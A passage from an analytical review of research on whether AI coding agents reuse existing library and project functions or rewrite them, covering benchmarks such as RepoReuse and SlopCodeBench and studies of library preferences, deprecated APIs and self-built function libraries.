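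The published figures allow a rough test of that objection. If recall had no effect, each of the nine models in the table would pass its recalled runs at the same rate as its other runs. Across all 567 runs, the recalled ones would still pass 84% of the time and the others 80%, because Fable 5.1, which solves nearly everything, contributes 26 recalled runs, while DeepSeek contributes only five. The test is rough because the nine models are not the same set as the eight in the August comparison, and the other runs include more than hand-rolled ones. Still, the mix of models alone can create a gap of about the size reported.

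Task difficulty could also produce a five-point gap in pass rates between the recalled and hand-rolled runs. All eight models solved six of the 21 tasks in every run, for 144 passes. Their published scores add up to 402 passes in 504 runs, so they passed 258 of the 360 runs on the other fifteen tasks, or 72%. If a run on one of those fifteen had a 72% chance of passing whether or not it used the feature, the gap would appear if the share of runs on the six easy tasks were about 18 percentage points higher among the recalled runs than among the hand-rolled ones.

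Task difficulty could well differ between the recalled and hand-rolled runs, because recall depends on the task. No model in the first round recalled `quote_column_name`, so that task contributed nothing to the recalled group. But if the easy tasks are easy partly because a hand-written fix is simple, they raise the pass rate of the hand-rolled runs, and the real advantage of the framework's feature is larger than five points. Checking this would require comparing recalled and hand-rolled runs of the same model on the same task. The posts don't include that comparison, although the raw runs should make it possible.

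Runs that came across the feature but submitted something else passed only 64% of the time. Task difficulty could explain this low rate even if leaving out the feature did no harm. An agent stuck on a hard task tends to search more files, which makes it more likely to come across the feature's name, so this group would include many failed runs on hard tasks.

The group is too large to ignore. If runs that found the feature in output and used it did as well as those that recalled it, the group must contain about a third of all runs for the overall pass rate to be 80%. Comparing all code that uses the feature with all code that doesn't would then widen the gap from 5 points to between 15 and 20. Again, harder tasks and weaker models could account for much of that.

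An experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna offers better evidence, because the model stayed the same. When Kryukov and Petrov gave Luna the Rails guides and API documentation, it used the intended features more often and wrote its own versions less often, but its solve rate barely changed. They don't give the recall figures, so the size of the change in style is unclear. More reasoning effort had a much clearer effect, raising Luna's solve rate from 73% at the default setting to about 86% and then 89%.

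Comparing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 supports the same conclusion. Sonnet 5 had higher recall, 25% against 16%, but solved six fewer runs. This evidence gives little reason to expect that making a model use more of Rails would help it pass many more tests. The case for using the framework's features therefore has to rest mainly on how easy the code is for people to maintain.

### Larger tasks and other frameworks

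The benchmark's second stage has 20 feature tickets on Fizzy, another Rails application. These are much harder than the small tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 92% of its runs on the small tasks but only 32% on the feature tickets. GPT-6 Astra led with 35% at its default effort and 53% at its maximum. The feature tickets don't have a recall score. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* describes the current method, in which hidden tests score each run from 0 to 1 and the site compares models by accuracy, speed, tokens and cost.

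A recall score would also be harder to define for these tickets. A small task depends on one Rails feature, so a scorer can look for that feature in the code. A new function in an application may involve a dozen such features, and good programmers could disagree about which ones it needs.

In the third stage, an agent builds or maintains an application over several steps, each starting from the code it left in the previous one. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) explains that because some of these tasks start with no application, most of the tests operate the finished program from outside, through a web browser or web requests. These tests work in any programming language, and Dementyev and Turner ran the same tasks with applications written in Rust, which cannot use Rails. Hand-rolled code from an early step could make a later step harder and so lower the score, but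 the score would not show the cause.

The move to larger tasks makes the benchmark more realistic, but it leaves recall figures for only the smallest tasks. A big feature gives an agent more chances to rebuild something that Rails or the application already has, and the Fizzy scores don't measure how often this happens.

For other frameworks, the easiest scores to find are pass rates. SvelteBench, which covers the web framework Svelte, ranks models by pass@1, the estimated chance that a single attempt passes the tests. On its leaderboard, 39 models score 100%, including Claude Sonnet 5, which solved only 70% of its runs on Writebook. The leaderboard doesn't record whether a model used a built-in feature or wrote its own version, so it can't show whether the problem seen in Rails also occurs in Svelte. The 41% recall comes from 21 tasks in one Rails application, and without similar counts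 for Django, React or Flutter, it can't be taken as a rate for frameworks in general.

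## Do coding agents reuse the functions already in a repository?

A model may have learned much of Rails's public manual in training, but the helper functions inside a project often have no manual, so an agent has to find them by reading the code. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested how well agents do this on a benchmark called RepoReuse, using eight pairs of model and harness. Depending on the pair, the agent called 49% to 76% of the library functions that a reference solution called, and 67% to 86% of the functions it had written itself in earlier steps.

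### Tasks built backwards from existing functions

RepoReuse has 75 chains of tasks, each with five turns. The chains use five established Python libraries, including the charting library seaborn. In each turn, the agent has to add a new file with three functions.

The researchers generated the tasks automatically. A program first mapped the library by recording which functions each function calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then started at an internal function, followed the calls one step at a time, and collected a few functions that could belong to one task. The model wrote the request, a reference solution that calls the collected functions, and 8 to 14 sample calls to serve as tests. The expected results came from running the reference solution, because the model's predictions could have been wrong. Checks confirmed that the reference solution passes the tests, that an empty solution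 fails, and that the reference solution calls the collected functions.

From the second turn on, the search for functions starts from the previous turn's code, so each reference solution builds on earlier ones. On average, it calls 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier turns. These functions are the reuse targets, and the agent's score depends on how many of them the agent also calls.

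The request describes what the new functions should do but never names a library function, because the agent could then search for the name. Every turn starts a fresh session, so the agent has no record of its earlier conversations, but the files it wrote remain. By default, the request also lists the functions from earlier turns, with their inputs, results and behaviour, and encourages the agent to use them. The general instructions ask it to reuse existing modules "where it makes sense" and forbid it to change existing files.

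### What counts as reuse, and what counts as a rewrite

Ma and colleagues use three main measures:

```text
reuse rate        = targets that the new code calls / all targets
recall            = targets that the agent read in this turn / all targets
duplicated chains = chains with at least one rewritten target so far / all chains
```

They calculate the first two measures separately for library functions and for the agent's own earlier functions. If a reference solution calls two library functions and the agent's code calls one of them, the reuse rate for that turn is 50%. Calling a function ten times counts the same as calling it once. Recall here concerns the files the agent opened and is unrelated to API recall in the Rails benchmark. A function counts as read if the agent opened even one line of it.

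The third measure needs a definition of "rewritten". A target counts as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. Python's built-in functions don't count, and the rule skips any target that calls fewer than three others. Suppose a project contains this function:

```python
def monthly_report(path):
    rows = load_rows(path)
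    rows = drop_duplicates(rows)
    rows = convert_currency(rows)
    totals = sum_by_month(rows)
    return format_table(totals)
```

It loads some sales records, removes duplicates, converts the amounts to one currency, adds them up by month and lays out the result as a table. Each step is a call to a helper, and there are five of them. An agent then writes:

```python
def sales_summary(path):
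    rows = convert_currency(drop_duplicates(load_rows(path)))
    totals = sum_by_month(rows)
    return [f"{month}: {total}" for month, total in totals.items()]
```

`sales_summary` calls four of the five helpers, exactly 80%, and never calls `monthly_report`. If `monthly_report` is a target, the rule counts it as rewritten. It would not if `sales_summary` called only three of the helpers. For a target with three or four helpers, the new code has to call all of them to reach 80%.

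The rule can be unfair to the agent. `monthly_report` returns a finished table, while `sales_summary` needs a list of short texts, so calling the existing function would have been awkward. Most programmers would move the four shared steps into a function that both can call. An agent in this benchmark can't do that because it can't edit `monthly_report`.

The rule can also miss a rewrite. If an agent replaces the helpers as well as the target, its code calls none of them and doesn't count as a rewrite. The rule may have missed the paper's main example for this reason. In the fourth turn of a seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. The fifth turn called for summaries of centred values and listed that function. The agent read the function's code, then wrote a new 262-line module that did the centring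 again. The reference solution called the earlier function and needed 68 lines. Both solutions passed all ten tests. The earlier function relies on seaborn's `GroupBy` class, and the parts of the new module that Ma and colleagues print don't use it, so the two probably share too few calls for the 80% rule to count the module as a rewrite.

Centring the data takes one line, `usable - usable.mean()`, and much of the other code guards against odd types of input. The earlier function returns nested tuples, which the new code would have had to unpack, so a programmer might reasonably prefer to work on the original table, but that hardly justifies writing 262 lines.

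### Eight pairs over five turns

The researchers ran each of four models in two harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent the model can only run shell commands, while OpenCode also has tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each of the eight pairs worked through all 375 turns, for a total of 3,000.

| Harness and model | Library targets called | Own earlier targets called | Tests passed | Chains with a rewrite by turn 5 |
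|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 91.6% | 25.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8% | 71.1% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 50.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 | 55.3% | 71.7% | 81.2% | 58.7% |
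| OpenCode, Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 57.3% |

The model made more difference than the harness. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash called the most existing functions, passed the most tests and left the fewest rewrites under both harnesses. Ma and colleagues didn't test any Claude models, so their results can't be compared directly with the Rails results.

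Their main argument concerns what happens as a chain gets longer. These are the averages over the eight pairs:

| Measure | Turn 1 (own functions: turn 2) | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier targets called | 83.9% | 69.1% |
| Chains with a rewritten function | 13.8% | 50.8% |

By the fifth turn, agents were reading far less of the relevant library code but calling almost as much of it. With Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, the share of target functions it read fell to 15.8% while the share it called was 50.8%, so the agent called at least 35% of the targets without opening them in that turn. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents pick up these functions from calls in their own earlier files. The models may also remember well-known libraries like seaborn from training, but that would not help with a company's private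 code, where reading less could do more damage.

The decline in reuse of the agent's own functions is larger, and a failure to look can't explain it, because every pair read at least 98.9% of its own earlier targets. Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents are not disposed to build on code they have found. Another possibility is that some of this code was not worth building on. Qwen3.7-plus passed all the tests in only about 30% of its turns, so it often left behind at least one faulty function, and an agent that notices the fault has a good reason to write a new function. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, whose earlier code was more often right, also reused more of it. Comparing reuse of functions that passed their tests with reuse of functions that failed would help decide between the two explanations, but Ma and colleagues don't report that comparison.

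Most of the rise from 13.8% to 50.8% follows from how the measure works. A chain that contains one rewrite counts as duplicated in every later turn, so the figure can never fall. If 13.8% of the chains that were still clean acquired a rewrite in each turn, about 48% (0.862⁵) would be clean after five turns and 52% would be duplicated, slightly more than the researchers found. Later turns also have more targets that an agent could rewrite. The figures fit a steady rate of rewriting at least as well as a growing one, though even at a steady rate, copies accumulate if nobody removes them.

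Ma and colleagues write that pass rates barely change while this happens. They publish overall pass rates in the first table but none for individual turns, so readers can't check that claim for the main experiment.

### A list of functions worked better than the code itself

In all the results so far, the agents had a list of the functions they had written earlier. In a further experiment, the researchers varied what the agent was given for one pair, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. Its request included either no notes, the usual list of interfaces (each function's name, inputs, results and behaviour), or the full source code of every earlier file. The earlier files were in the project in all three settings.

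| Notes on earlier turns | Own earlier targets called | Tests passed | Chains with a rewrite by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse, but the full source code did not increase it. The share of tests passed differed by no more than about two percentage points. Because the tasks and the model stayed the same, this is the paper's clearest evidence that ordinary tests can miss a large difference in how agents build on existing code.

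It is less clear why the list worked. The note with the interfaces also included a reminder that the agent was encouraged to reuse them, and the note with the source code did not. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the list from that of the reminder. Every setting included a general instruction to reuse existing modules, but the reminder was more specific. Two more runs would have helped separate the effects, one with the list alone and one with the source code and the same reminder. The result also comes from a single model, which reused relatively little in the main test.

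With the list, the agent called 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. It also opened 13.5 files per turn instead of 27.7, so apparently it relied on the list and looked around less. But a typical turn has 1.9 library targets and 2.4 earlier functions, and the agent would still call about 2.6 of these 4.3 targets with the list, compared with 1.8 without it. Such lists are therefore a possible remedy.

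### Would a good programmer call the same functions?

If an agent's reuse rate is 60%, the missing 40% are not necessarily mistakes. The targets come from one reference solution, written by a model told to use those functions. Another sound solution might call a different function, or use two lines of pandas where the reference uses an internal helper. It might also call a function from the fourth turn that itself calls the target, but the measure ignores such indirect calls. Nobody gave the 75 chains to human programmers, so it is unknown whether a careful person would score 95% or 65%.

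This problem affects the absolute rates most. In the memory experiment, the same model received the same requests with different notes, so an unreasonable target would have been unreasonable in all three settings. The comparison between models is fairly safe for the same reason. Comparing the second turn with the fifth is riskier because the tasks differ, with only three earlier functions to choose from in the second turn and twelve by the fifth.

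Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that five Python libraries are a narrow base. *Needle in the Repo*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence from another language. This benchmark of 21 small C++ projects checks a change's structure as well as its behaviour, including whether the agent reuses what the project already has. In 64 of 483 attempts, the code behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. Another 36.2% of attempts passed both kinds of check, so roughly a quarter of the correctly behaving changes failed on structure. Those failures cover nine aspects of design, though, so the figure is not a rate of missed reuse.

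### Agents that extend their own programs

The ban on editing existing files makes RepoReuse less like ordinary work, where a programmer can change an old function to suit a new purpose. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has no such ban. In it, agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and then extended them as the requirements changed.

Each program goes through three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across all programs. One program searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it has to find fixed text and simple patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that follow the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite. The agent sees only the new requirements and its own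 earlier code, not the tests. The researchers specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

GPT-5.5 did best of the paper's 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Each checkpoint's tests include those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. No model completed any program without a failure.

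Orlanski and colleagues measure code quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either repeat the structure of other lines or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's total complexity score that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and a function's score is that number multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. If a program has one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines, and six functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each, the large function scores 12 × 10 = 120, and the small ones score 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 120 together. Only the large function counts towards erosion, so erosion is 120 out of 240, or 50%.

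Verbosity rose from start to end in 75.5% of the runs, and erosion rose in 77%. The extra verbosity came mainly from duplicated code, which is the more relevant result for reuse. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns, which are small faults of style, grew by only 0.3%.

Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes one of these copies from an earlier version of the benchmark. At the third checkpoint of a task to build a digital circuit simulator, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote `parse_literal`, a 65-line function that reads numbers such as `0b101`. The next checkpoint introduced a third value, X, for signals whose state is unknown. Opus wrote `parse_3val_literal`, a 75-line function that largely repeated the first. It never merged the two, although it had four more checkpoints to do so and the file grew to 5,204 lines. It also wrote a second version of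 the class that evaluates circuits, and two of that class's main functions were exact copies apart from their data types.

Orlanski proposes a single function with an option that allows X. Another way is to let the old function call the new one:

```python
def parse_literal(text):
    value, unknown, width = parse_3val_literal(text)
    if unknown:
        raise CircParseError("X is not allowed here")
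    return value, width
```

`parse_3val_literal` returns the number, a marker for any unknown digits, and the width in bits. If the marker shows an X, `parse_literal` rejects the text. Otherwise it returns the two values the rest of the program expects. The original can also raise a different error for invalid user input, and reproducing that would take another line or two. A later fix to how the program reads hexadecimal numbers would then be needed in only one place.

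A tool can find edited copies of code, or Type-3 clones, by comparing structure. SlopCodeBench doesn't count a hand-written equivalent of a library function unless it matches one of the benchmark's wasteful patterns. A few patterns do cover such code. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists rules on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard for loops that could use `enumerate` and for hand-written versions of `min` and `max`.

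An example from Claude Opus 4.7 would escape a search for copies in its first instance. For a program called forge, the model initially used `argparse`, the standard library's module for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint it had removed `argparse` and read the options by hand, roughly like this:

```python
if word == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
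    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The first branch handles `--role admin`, where the value is the next word, and the second handles `--role=admin`. `argparse` accepts both forms after a single call, `parser.add_argument("--role")`. Opus wrote a pair of branches like this for each of seven options, and the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Opus may have dropped `argparse` because of two behaviours that a programmer can change while keeping the module. The first version passed on everything after the command without parsing it, so an option typed there would not have reached `argparse`. `argparse` also prints errors as plain text by default, and forge has to report them as JSON.

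### Comparing agents with people, and old models with new ones

SlopCodeBench is one of the few studies here that compares agents' code with human code. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub. On average, 19% of the lines in those projects were verbose, compared with 44% in the agents' programs. Erosion was 34% in the GitHub projects and 68% in the agents' programs.

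The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human projects are maintained software of many sizes, while the agents wrote new programs under a prompt that told them they only had to satisfy the specification. The researchers also chose which patterns to count as wasteful partly from verbose code they had observed, so the patterns may fit agents' habits better than people's. People's code also became more verbose in 68% of the projects with enough history to tell, not far below the agents' 75.5%. Verbosity rose faster in the agents' code, by 1.4 percentage points per checkpoint, against a median of 0.2 points between sampled commits in the human projects. However, a checkpoint and a sampled commit are hardly the same amount of work.

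Some repetition in human-written code is also deliberate, and a clone detector can't distinguish it from accidental repetition. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of AI models, has a verbosity of 45%, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate set of files for each family of models. This lets developers change one family without breaking another.

Later models copy less, at least in most runs. The leaderboard in late November 2026 included these results:

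| Model | Reasoning effort | Checkpoints passed | Lines that are structural copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 20.3% |
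| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Sol's results show why one row shouldn't be given too much weight. Its share of copied lines was eight times as high at the higher effort, and a few large duplicated files could be enough to cause that. Still, GPT-6 Astra's share was under 2%, far below the older Claude models' share of about 9%. But Astra still put much of the complexity into a few large functions, with erosion of 56% at the higher effort and 70% at medium.

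Orlanski and colleagues also tested a prompt that warned against verbose habits such as needless checks and deep nesting. With it, GPT-5.4's verbosity fell from 33% to 24%, and GPT-5.5's from 32% to 21%. However, GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. The prompt had no instruction to look for existing functions, and its instruction to avoid "a ton of helper methods" may have discouraged the small shared functions that prevent duplicated code.

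The share of copied lines barely predicted the pass rate at the next checkpoint. The correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The total length of the program was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21.

Agents also repeat themselves within a single task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that write a script to reproduce a bug or inspect a value, then write nearly the same script again instead of editing the first. Two scripts count as near-duplicates if they share at least 60% of their combined distinct lines. For example, two ten-line scripts with eight lines in common have 12 distinct lines between them, so they share 67% and qualify. Many of these scripts never enter the project, so the repetition mainly adds time and computing costs.

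### Longer patches than the reference

A patch can also be too long without containing any copies. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 112 long programming tasks drawn from university courses, published research code and the histories of real projects. Each task has many smaller units with their own tests. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with repeated restarts, completed 25% of the tasks.

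Li and colleagues compared the length of patches from six agent harnesses with the reference, counting only the units each harness solved. On average, the patches ranged from 1.58 times the length of the reference for Claude Code to 2.54 times for mini-SWE-agent. The harnesses didn't all solve the same units, so part of the difference between them may come from the tasks.

Li and colleagues attribute the extra lines to agents imposing a uniform style, adding many comments, and rewriting existing blocks of the project when they don't fully understand it. Only the last has much to do with reuse, and even there, "rewrite" could mean replacing a block rather than adding a second version beside it. The researchers don't report what share of the lines comes from each habit, and they acknowledge that the reference patch is not the only good one. Ma and colleagues cite LoopsBench, among other work,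 as an early sign that agents duplicate code. But patch length is weak evidence of duplication, since an agent could call every function the reference calls and still write twice as many lines if half of them were comments.

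## Why do models write code that already exists?

A model that counts words with a loop may never have learned about `Counter`, or it may know `Counter` well and write the loop anyway. The finished code looks the same in both cases. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change what the model knows, sees or gains, and check whether the code changes too. The main candidates make different predictions:

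| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the function | It can't name the function even when somebody asks, and new or rare functions suffer most |
| It knows the function but doesn't recall it | It can recommend the function, yet doesn't use it without a hint |
| It doesn't search the project | It rewrites functions from files that it never opened |
| It sees the function and still doesn't call it | It rewrites functions that it has just read |
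| Its training rewarded only passing tests | A reward for quality changes its habits |
| Installing a package is costly | It uses installed packages freely but rarely adds new ones |

Several of these can be true at once, even within one program.

### Functions that have changed their names

Models learn libraries largely from code published before their training ended, and some of that code is out of date. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the function `torch.gels` became `torch.lstsq` in 2019 and then `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. PyTorch's developers deprecated the older names, which means they advised against using them and planned to remove them.

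Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 functions in public code that called one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from CodeGen-350M to GPT-3.5, and all are now obsolete. Of the lines that called either version, 25% to 37% called the deprecated one, depending on the model.

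The code above the gap strongly influenced which name the models wrote. When the human author had gone on to use the old name, the models also used it in 70% to 90% of cases. When the author had used the new name, the models used the old one in only 9% to 18%. So the models could often produce either name. Wang and colleagues blame old code in the training data and the models' lack of information about which functions are deprecated. That is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it by training models on different data.

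In their results, the model's line called neither version in 69% to 90% of all cases. Some of those lines may have begun a hand-written replacement, but others may only have prepared a variable for the call. The researchers did not separate the two.

The influence of nearby code has outlasted those models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four agents add a function to a small web application. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol. There were six choices between two versions that both worked, such as a chain of `if` statements or a dictionary lookup:

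```python
if priority == 1:
    label = "low"
elif priority == 2:
    label = "high"

label = LABELS[priority]
```

The `if` statements test each number in turn, while the last line looks the number up in a table. With no examples to follow, all four agents favoured the same version of each pair. When every existing file used the other version, they switched to it in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing files used different versions, the agents nearly always followed the files that handled the same kind of record as the new function.

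The agents had instructions to follow the conventions of the existing code, so they were partly doing as they were told. The experiment also didn't test whether agents reuse functions. But it suggests how code that duplicates library functions could spread. An agent that finds three hand-written date parsers beside its new file may well write a fourth, even if it knows the library function.

### Too much NumPy

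*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found many cases in which models imported more libraries than their tasks needed, which suggests that models don't simply avoid libraries. The researchers gave eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, 525 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and collected three answers to each. They left out tasks whose descriptions named a library from the reference solution. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-3B.

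NumPy is a library for calculating with large arrays of numbers. Models imported it for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. When a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it in 35% to 45% of cases, depending on the model.

A different choice from the reference is not always a needless one. One task asks for the averages of some lists of random whole numbers, which either of these functions can calculate:

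```python
numpy.mean(numbers)
statistics.mean(numbers)
```

The `statistics` module comes with Python. NumPy is a separate package, so using it here adds a dependency, a package the program needs to run. If the program already uses NumPy, there is little reason to object.

The prompt also encouraged imports by telling the models to "Choose, import and use at least one external library". A model had to import some package even when the standard library could handle the task, and NumPy was an obvious candidate. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with two softer prompts, one of which didn't mention external libraries. They report similar preferences, so the original wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

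Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. Pandas, a library for working with tables, appeared in 58% of the computation tasks, while its newer competitor Polars appeared in none. When the researchers asked for initial code for a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer framework whose popularity was growing faster.

Twist and colleagues conclude that models favour older, well-established libraries, but age and popularity alone don't explain the choice in one of their examples. For a distributed computing project, which spreads work over several machines, 52% of answers used Dask and 0.4% used Celery, even though Celery is nearly six years older and had about twice as many GitHub stars (user bookmarks). Dask may have suited the project better, since Celery is best known for running background jobs.

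The models also often defaulted to Python. The researchers described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

The researchers suggest that the companies favour Python when choosing training data or during later training. They could not check this because the companies rarely disclose their data.

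These results make it unlikely that those models, at least, avoid libraries in general. A tendency to write the most familiar code would fit the results better. It could produce NumPy in one program and a hand-written loop in another, since loops are far more common in published Python than calls to `math.prod`. But this explanation is an extrapolation, because Twist and colleagues didn't count missed library functions.

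### Recommending one thing and writing another

The same study offers some of the best evidence that a model can identify a suitable tool and still not use it. The researchers also asked the models to rank languages by suitability for each of the five projects. A model's top-ranked language was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 combinations of model and project. For a web server that handles many requests at once, GPT-4o-mini ranked Go first, Rust second and Python eighth, but when writing the code it used JavaScript in 73% of its answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%.

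In a further test, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to think step by step about which language to use before writing code. For the trading platform, its use of Python fell from 100% of answers to 5%. The model already had the information it needed to choose another language, but didn't use it when simply asked for code. The study didn't include a matching test for library functions, such as asking a model for the best way to count words and then checking whether it uses `Counter` in an ordinary program.

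Some newer evidence comes from *What Fable Actually Chooses* by Amplifying, a firm that studies which tools coding agents choose and addresses its findings to software vendors. Claude Fable chose custom code 21.4% of the time, compared with 11% two model generations earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 20.5% of the time. The sample includes 16 custom caches, which store results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or calculate them again. In all 16, the model left a note naming Redis, a widely used caching program, as the replacement.

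Ignorance can't explain those 16 cases, and they may not be mistakes. Redis usually runs as a separate server, which somebody has to install and maintain. A small project may be better off with a simple cache and a note about what to do when the project grows.

Models from different companies show this tendency. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5.3, with Anthropic's, running Claude Opus 4.6. The most common choice was the same for both agents in 7 of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. In an earlier survey by Amplifying, 252 of Claude Code's 2,073 main choices were custom code. However, these surveys cover whole tools and services. Calling a function that is already on the machine doesn't add the cost of running a server, so models could have quite different reasons for not using it.

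### Reading the code and still not calling it

Whether a model reuses a project's own functions depends more on searching the code than on memory. In the RepoReuse experiment, agents were more likely to call a library function if they had read it. Pairs of model and harness that viewed at least 900 lines per turn found 47% to 61% of the relevant library functions, while pairs that viewed fewer than 700 found 35% to 42%.

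Both results are correlations. A function that is easy to find may also be easy to use, and a stronger model may be better at both searching and reusing. Ma and colleagues deleted the libraries' test files before the agents started, because tests often reveal how internal functions behave. In an ordinary project an agent can read the tests, so searching might help more there.

The agents also rewrote their own functions that they had already read, perhaps because some of this code wasn't worth building on. Research on systems that build their own libraries gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

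### Libraries that models build for themselves

The idea of these systems is that a model saves useful functions as it works and calls them in later problems, which should save effort and prevent errors. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, tested three of them:

- LEGO-Prover turns written mathematical proofs into formal ones that a computer can check. It stores lemmas, which are small proved results, for use in later proofs.
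- TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics problems and questions about tables, and saves some of the functions.
- AgentOptimizer builds a set of Python functions from practice problems, then offers them to the model on new ones.

LEGO-Prover rarely reused lemmas. In its successful attempts with five models, it supplied 1,583 lemmas. The names of 346 appeared in at least one proof, but only four appeared in more than one proof. Many lemmas were too specialised to reuse. For example, one gave a formula for the product of a particular series of sums of powers of 2 and 3, which few other problems would need.

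TroVE reused functions often, but most were trivial. With Llama 3.1, its correct answers called `sum_column`, which adds up a column, 2,326 times. Some of the saved functions were also wrong:

```python
def is_cube(x):
    return x ** 3 == x
```

The function's name suggests that it tests for cube numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2). But it checks whether a number equals its own cube, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1, so later programs should not reuse it. AgentOptimizer saved more substantial functions, and with GPT-4o the researchers counted 44 reuses in 154 correct geometry solutions.

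The systems' creators had reported gains of about 9 to 11 percentage points over simpler methods, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that extra computing explained most of the gains they could reproduce. With o3-mini, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% of a sample of problems at a cost of $218, while the simpler method solved 19.4% for $16.50. On a budget of about $17, LEGO-Prover solved 15.3%.

TroVE generates 15 answers per problem and takes a majority vote, but the baseline in its original evaluation had only five. When both had 15, Llama 3.1 solved 40.1% of the algebra problems without a library and 36.3% with TroVE. AgentOptimizer showed no gain in geometry despite its larger budget. With GPT-4o, AgentOptimizer solved 64.2% for $11.22, while the simpler method solved 66.3% for $1.28.

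Some advantages remained after the correction, but reuse doesn't explain them. With Llama 3.1, LEGO-Prover still did better than the simpler method at equal cost. However, it solved 30.9% of problems when the researchers prevented it from sharing lemmas between problems, and 29.0% when it could share them. With CodeLlama, TroVE kept a five-point lead in precalculus, although the researchers found only one saved function for that subject.

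These systems mostly ran on small or older models, and proving theorems is very different from maintaining a web application. But the results add a cause missing from the table at the start of this section. Sometimes a model writes new code because the existing functions are too narrow, too simple or faulty. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that such systems would do better with libraries written by people.

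### Rewards and missing packages

Companies often train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a solution, a program runs the tests, and training makes approaches that pass more likely. If the reward depends only on the tests, a hand-written counting loop that passes them gets the same reward as a call to Python's `Counter`.

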